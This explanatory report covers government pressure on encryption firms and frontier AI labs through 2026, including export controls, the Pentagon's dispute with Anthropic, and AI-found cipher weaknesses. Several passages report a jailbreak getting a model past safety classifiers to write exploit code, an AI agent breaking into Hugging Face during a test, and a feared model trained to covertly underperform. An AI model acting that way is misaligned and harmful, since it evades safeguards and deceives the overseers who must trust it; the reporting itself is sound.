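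Apple cannot switch the setting off for its customers. The writer Alexander Cohen explained in a comment on Schneier's *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026) that Apple designed the setting so that only a customer's trusted devices, and not Apple's own servers, can change it.

By withdrawing the setting from Britain, Apple avoided giving the British government access to the data of people in other countries, but it did little to protect its British customers. Apple again holds the keys to new British customers' backups, and police with a warrant can obtain those backups. For that reason Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that Apple had in effect complied, though Apple could still say that it had never built a back door.

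### The case for access and the engineers' reply

The British government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that the same should apply online. It says that Apple had helped catch criminals for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This argument is stronger than critics usually allow, because a backup can contain evidence of child abuse or a planned attack that police can find nowhere else. In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services once they learned that access existed.

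The size of the problem is harder to establish. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted the next year that it had counted many of them more than once. A locked phone also does not necessarily prevent investigators from solving a case, since they may have other evidence or, as in San Bernardino, another way to unlock the phone.

Engineers reply that they cannot build a means of access that only honest officials will use. In 2015 fifteen specialists, including several who had written the 1997 report on key recovery, renewed its warnings in *Keys Under Doormats*. They also argued that a company that built access for one government would find it hard to refuse others.

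Dual EC soon gave them an example. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted unauthorised code in its firewall software. Juniper's products used Dual EC with the company's own point $Q$, and the intruder had replaced it with another. Anyone who knew the matching $d$ could have read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect. Wong (2015) noted in *Juniper's backdoor* that the attack takes only minutes. The NSA had promoted a design that allowed for a secret key, and an outsider had apparently substituted their own. In 2024 hackers linked to China broke into American telephone companies and copied information that the companies had gathered for court-ordered surveillance.

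These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show that every form of access is equally dangerous. Apple has held the keys to ordinary iCloud backups for years without any known theft of them. British ministers can fairly ask why an arrangement most customers already accept is intolerable when the law requires it. The best answer is that some customers, such as journalists, dissidents and officials, face attackers capable of breaking into Apple, and the notice takes the stronger option away from everyone to gain access to a few people's data.

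### Designing a product the company cannot open

Apple's most effective resistance was a design choice it made before any order arrived. A company that holds its customers' keys can only argue about whether it must use them, as Yahoo and Lavabit did. Apple tied the phone's encryption to the passcode, so in 2016 the FBI could only demand new software, which was a much harder request to defend in court. Apple also went on to close gaps that investigators used. In 2018 it began to cut off data connections through the charging port once a phone had been locked for an hour, which hampered the machines police used to guess passcodes.

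Redesign works without a sympathetic judge, even if the order is secret. It also protects customers from thieves and the company's own staff, so Apple could sell it as a feature. But it harms users who lose their data because they forgot a passcode, and victims of crimes that police then fail to solve.

End-to-end encryption protects only the data that a company gives up the ability to read. Apple still holds the keys to iCloud mail, contacts and calendars, even for customers who use the strongest setting. A government can also respond by regulating the design itself. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets officials compel technical help, and Castro reports that a Canadian bill with new capability requirements passed the Senate on 3 December 2026 and returned to the House of Commons. In its British case, Apple disputes that the power to issue notices extends to which security services a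 company may offer. If the tribunal rejects that argument, a firm may need the home secretary's permission to sell British customers a product it cannot open.

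## Reporting duties and export orders for AI models, 2023 to 2026

The frontier AI labs, which train the most capable AI models, came under pressure over the product itself, as encryption firms had in the 1990s. Yahoo, Lavabit and Apple had come under pressure over their customers' data. President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act to make the labs report on their work. President Trump's administration cancelled that duty, and its later use of export law, in June 2026, kept two models off the market for 18 days.

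### Reports on large training runs

In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Act's power to demand information from industry. Until the Commerce Department settled on a better definition, it applied to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Ten thousand AI chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, would take

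$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 290 days, to reach the higher threshold. Probably no model on the market at the time had crossed it.

Developers had to keep the government informed of what large models they were training or planning, how they protected the training from intruders, and who held the weights. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model. Like the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, the order gave officials an early look at the work but no power to stop it. The NSA's review was voluntary, however, while reporting under the order was mandatory.

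Critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to equip the country for war, and that its power to collect information was meant for measuring what industry could produce. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, Republicans and much of the industry called the order an overreach. The Act's wording is broad, and a government that may need AI for defence has some reason to ask who is building it. Safety-test results are harder to fit under the Act, because they reveal little about industrial capacity.

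Several of the largest AI labs had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks, so Biden's October 2023 executive order mostly made compulsory what they had already offered. None of them is known to have challenged the order in court, and no judge ever decided whether the Defense Production Act authorized its reporting requirements. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

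### The rule on model weights

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, an export rule that dealt mainly with chips. It also required licences to export the weights of some closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights, with the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. The rule therefore took account of what foreigners could already get, which President Clinton had refused to do for encryption in 1996.

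The rule also did not affect most of the labs' business. It controlled the weights, so a foreign customer could still query a model running on an American server, and The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) notes that the Biden administration never tried to block releases at home. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

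Some investors believed Biden's officials had wanted much more. On a podcast in December 2024, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs AI start-ups, recalled that officials he met in Washington that spring had told him the government intended to control AI through a few large companies. When he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already taught everywhere, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to this mathematics.

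This is one person's report of private conversations, by someone with a financial interest in the outcome who had by then endorsed Trump. If officials did say it, they would probably have needed a new law to act on it, like the one Admiral Inman failed to get for cryptography in the 1970s.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Trump's own scheme for reviewing models was voluntary. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allowed developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. In the 1990s the agency had only advised on encryption licences. The order expressly ruled out using the scheme as authority for a mandatory licence.

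A week later Anthropic, a leading AI lab, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Fable was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watched its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

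Researchers at Amazon found such a trick, known as a jailbreak. It got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

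The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow problem. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both accounts could be broadly true, since officials could have approved the model on Tuesday and changed their minds on Friday.

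At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

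In the 1990s, companies often sold Americans weak encryption because making a separate export version was too much trouble. This time Americans lost the product altogether, although export law gives the Commerce Department no obvious power to stop a company from serving them. Anthropic had not withdrawn the models when officials asked, but it did within hours of the letter, which makes the letter coercive even if the security concern was sincere.

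### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip firms about particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second allows controls when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such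 as China and Russia.

Neither power clearly applied, because nothing had left the country. Customers use Fable remotely and never receive its weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and that advice was still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Both the advice and the bill suggest that the government was claiming a power it had not previously thought it had, though the bill is weaker evidence because Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify existing law.

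Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. A week later he withdrew the controls. The withdrawal made a ruling on the legal question less likely, much as changes in the encryption rules had interrupted Karn's and Bernstein's lawsuits.

### The security case and its critics

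The government's case starts with the model's abilities. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Since Fable was the same model, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. If the jailbreak was serious, every day the model stayed available helped attackers, whereas acting on a false alarm would cost one company some weeks of sales.

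Officials also blamed Anthropic for the order. They had told the company that this release would be the first test of the June executive order, and felt that it did not take their request seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. It tested eight other models, and all could write the same exploit code as Fable. They included Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Software firms had made the same foreign-availability argument in the 1990s, but their evidence, a count of product brochures, was weaker.

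Critics outside the company made the same point. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, compared the order with the controls on encryption and objected that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, less often than an earlier Mythos model.

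Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, though the government has published nothing that contradicts them. They show that the output in Amazon's report was harmless, or at least commonplace, but they do not rule out that someone could have developed the trick into one that unlocked the abilities only Mythos had. Officials also had to consider that possibility on 12 June. Anthropic's best answer to it was that thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that general.

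The objections to the process are stronger, because they hold even if the danger was real. Officials acted about a day after a phone call from the head of another technology company. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and were not required to. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so the company could not show that it had fixed the problem.

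Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the controls (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposed a new agency to assess such claims and apply milder remedies first. Without one, he argued, a company's unverified allegation can decide what the public may use. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law with a fair and open procedure.

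Without a published reason for the order, people proposed other explanations. Froman reported in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some blamed Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telephone company. Others saw the order as a continuation of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which had already declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Amazon report is the best-supported trigger, since both Sacks and Anthropic pointed to a jailbreak, but the quarrel may have made officials less patient.

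### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

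By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also raised more false alarms during routine programming work. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier probably did little to keep that information from anyone.

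The company's other promises may have mattered more to officials. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff to work with the government's testers. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its findings on hackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic did not call any of it a condition of lifting the controls, but it announced the commitments in the same post as the end of the controls. They went well beyond the voluntary review that Trump had set up four weeks earlier.

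Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. The first criterion amounts to checking foreign availability before acting, which nobody had required Lutnick to do.

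The Foreign Policy In Focus article took the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain its restriction while similar tools were on sale elsewhere. That may have played a part, but the controls had also worked. Unlike PGP, which anyone could copy, Fable ran only on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so one letter was enough to remove it everywhere. Eighteen days later, the government had a new filter and Anthropic was cooperating more.

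### Releases by negotiation

In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners approved by the government. It called the limit a short-term step and released the model widely in July, after further talks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

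Executives were more critical in private. One described the arrangement to Politico as "a de facto European-style licensing regime", The Next Web reported. An adviser to several labs said the labs were afraid to press the White House for clearer rules because lobbying too hard might lead to export controls on them. Software firms had similar fears about their licences in the 1990s, but the labs' fears were based on a recent example.

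Kessler soon made the threat nearly explicit. In July, a member of Congress asked him what would happen if the next lab did not come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that declined the review risked losing its foreign customers, so the review was not really voluntary.

The White House announced in August that it had finished the review framework but would not publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose national-security risks, though a person familiar with the official briefing told Fortune (2026) that nobody had clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Smaller labs complained that a few large companies were shaping the rules. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports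 that even those companies were working largely from memory. Biden's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations was a crude measure of danger, but developers could at least tell whether it applied.

The framework also had no procedure for companies to report incidents publicly before a model's release. That gap had mattered in July, when Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the break-in during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for stronger duties to share information. The 2023 order might not have helped much, because it called for test results but set up no system for reporting accidents.

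### Michael's remark and the rules in December 2026

In late September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". The vice president presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

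Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is in charge of the reporting system. The day after that meeting, an interviewer from The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were, and cited the government's past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also pointed to June, when by his account the controls came within two hours after Anthropic refused to pull back its model.

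Michael described export controls as a way to discipline companies. Officials in the 1990s had been careful not to do so in public, and had defended the encryption controls as a way to protect intelligence.

In December 2026 the labs face few published federal rules but considerable federal pressure. The June executive order gives no authority to license models, and the accord is only a promise. Ordinary export law still applies, and Lutnick withdrew his letter without giving up the claim that letting a foreigner use a model is an export. He or a successor could send another letter to any lab. Two US House of Representatives bills from the summer, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would put reporting and federal oversight into law.

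The clearest duties come from the states, although the White House has tried to stop them from regulating AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The largest developers risk fines of up to $1 million if they break the law. California's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold Biden used in 2023.

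## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Four months before the export order of June 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of sale for its AI model, Claude. In the encryption cases, the government had mostly tried to keep a product from spreading or to weaken it before it spread. This time it wanted to use Claude more freely than Anthropic would allow.

### The two excluded uses

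American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

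These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see what officials asked the model, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon accepted the restrictions for about two years. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged polite e-mails and draft clauses for three months while both sides argued their case in public.

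### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he called the company's concerns understandable but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

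Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Agencies began dropping Claude the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

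The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

### Whether the legal powers fitted

The Defense Production Act's priority power suits a factory that already makes what the government needs, but Hegseth wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic did not offer. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders generally let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise. If officials had demanded a retrained model, Anthropic could have argued, as Apple did in 2016, that the demand compelled speech. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court considered these questions.

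He based the designation on two procurement laws. The first, from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems. It targets adversaries who might sabotage such a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise undermine it. The secretary must first determine in writing that no milder measure would work, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a rarely used law that Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts with the ordinary ways of ending a contract.

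Critics doubted that either law applied, because Congress had been worried about hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had even less legal support, and government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorised it.

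### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. It denied wanting either of the excluded uses. WFMD reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier any say. Somebody has to interpret a contractual limit, and an unclear case may come up during an operation. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception. That arrangement would be hard for a commander under fire to accept.

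The Pentagon also feared that if Anthropic disapproved of a mission, it could train the next version of its model to hold back, and that testers might not notice. Critics of DES once had a similar suspicion about the NSA. Michael pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

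Large AI models from every supplier carry a risk of hidden behaviour. The government conceded that Claude was technically no more dangerous than any other "black box" model, but it singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei gave practical reasons for both limits. Anthropic had concluded from its tests that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also believed that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection.

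Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company claimed only the right to refuse certain sales and to explain its refusal in public without being punished. The Pentagon could still buy a different model for the two excluded uses, which answers much of the complaint about a corporate veto. That answer would be weaker if every leading lab insisted on the same limits, since a few executives would then effectively be setting military policy.

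Even if the Pentagon was right about the contract, it did not need such broad measures. If it disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have used its ordinary purchasing power and bought elsewhere. Ordering thousands of other companies to stop dealing with a supplier is a penalty, and the Pentagon's 24 February threat to do so was coercion.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each procurement law. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. Her ruling (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon maintained its ban had survived the ruling, and the designation under the 2018 law was indeed before a different court.

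The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. Its *Order* (2026) weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, violated its right to a hearing and misused the 2010 law. Her main evidence came from the government's own papers:

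- The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. It said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.
- On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

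The government replied that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused quietly. The timing partly supports this, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public statement, although news reports had already covered the dispute for weeks. But the ultimatum undermines the claim about sabotage, because a new contract should not have reassured Hegseth if he truly feared that Anthropic would tamper with its models.

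The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the second designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

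The different statutes explain only part of the conflict between the rulings. Lin required a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none, whereas the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's prediction. Katsas's approach is defensible in wartime, when a wrong guess could lead to deaths. It also gives a supplier little chance to disprove a fear about models it has not yet built.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court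 would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The request was still pending in early December 2026. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may use the 2018 law to exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' military work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott and from most of the agencies that carried out Trump's order. The government's appeal against her March injunction is on hold at both sides' request because of the Washington case.

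### What other companies did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a message to staff that later leaked. Rival products had helped American firms argue against the export controls of the 1990s, but in 2026 they helped the government because it could replace a supplier that refused.

Many people in the industry still supported Anthropic in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity, and 38 people from major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and civil-liberties groups also filed briefs. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists only one brief supporting the government, from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank.

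No rival lab appears on that docket in its own name, but four technology trade associations filed a joint brief, which let companies object without each confronting an important customer. The associations told Lin that contractors were already having to rework products containing Claude, and that their members feared similar treatment. One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

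### The NSA and Mythos

The government did not treat every Anthropic product as dangerous. On 7 April the company announced that it would provide its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Later that month, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun deploying it, even though the agency is part of the Defense Department and the appeals court had just left the second designation in force. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use Mythos too.

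Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that analysts can check a software flaw reported by a model before they act on it, whereas there may be no time to check the output of a model built into a weapons system. But the designation did not draw that distinction, and Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying the military itself for up to six months.

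The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that the government needed Anthropic's best models even while trying to exclude the company. Anthropic also needed the government, because far more of its business than its $200 million agreement depended on federal approval. Its other customers wanted to keep their own government contracts. While suing the Pentagon, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national-security customers.

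The Pentagon could do without Anthropic's older models sooner than the company could have replaced billions of dollars in revenue, and in September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's bargaining power lay in models it had yet to deliver, because a Claude model does not improve after delivery and a customer who wants a better one has to go back to the company.

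## The NSA's request to pause AI cryptography research in 2026

While the Pentagon was trying to do without Anthropic, the company's models were becoming good at codebreaking, an NSA specialty. In the autumn of 2026 the agency reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their research on breaking ciphers. By early December it was also considering lasting restrictions. Officials and the labs have confirmed that AI models found new weaknesses in encryption, but almost all public information about the request comes from anonymous sources.

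### The attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break RSA and most other public-key systems now in use, so NIST has been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. HAWK was a candidate that had survived two years of expert review.

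HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key is a disguised version of a simple lattice, and the private key undoes the disguise. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the grid exactly onto itself, would help an attacker. They did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice, but Mythos found one. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK now takes about $2^{38}$ steps instead of $2^{64}$, which makes the attack about 67 million times faster. The larger versions are still impractical to break. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key length, but the scheme would lose much of its appeal.

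The other attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. In the best attacks of this type on seven rounds, the attacker prepares an enormous table of partial results and checks guesses against it. One stage required trying 256 possibilities. Mythos devised a "fingerprint" that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but combined with other shortcuts it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

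Neither attack endangered anything in use, but each cost only about $100,000 in computing. A researcher who was not an expert on lattices supervised the HAWK attack, which took about 60 hours. Mythos at first gave up on AES on the grounds that improvement was impossible, but changed its approach after only a few messages urging it to look for something new. It then developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was correct.

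Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers in June and sent the US government advance copies of its research, then published both papers in full. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography that people were relying on, and said that academics, government and industry would have to answer together.

### What officials and the labs have confirmed

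On 30 November Anthropic published further research on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that the government is already adopting. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said it was now "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". The danger is remote because the proposed attack would need a quantum computer with astronomical resources, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) explained in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*.

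Two days later the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices, the NSA added that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to upgrade.

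On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic corrected the widespread assumption that the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found other weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

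The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. Both moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

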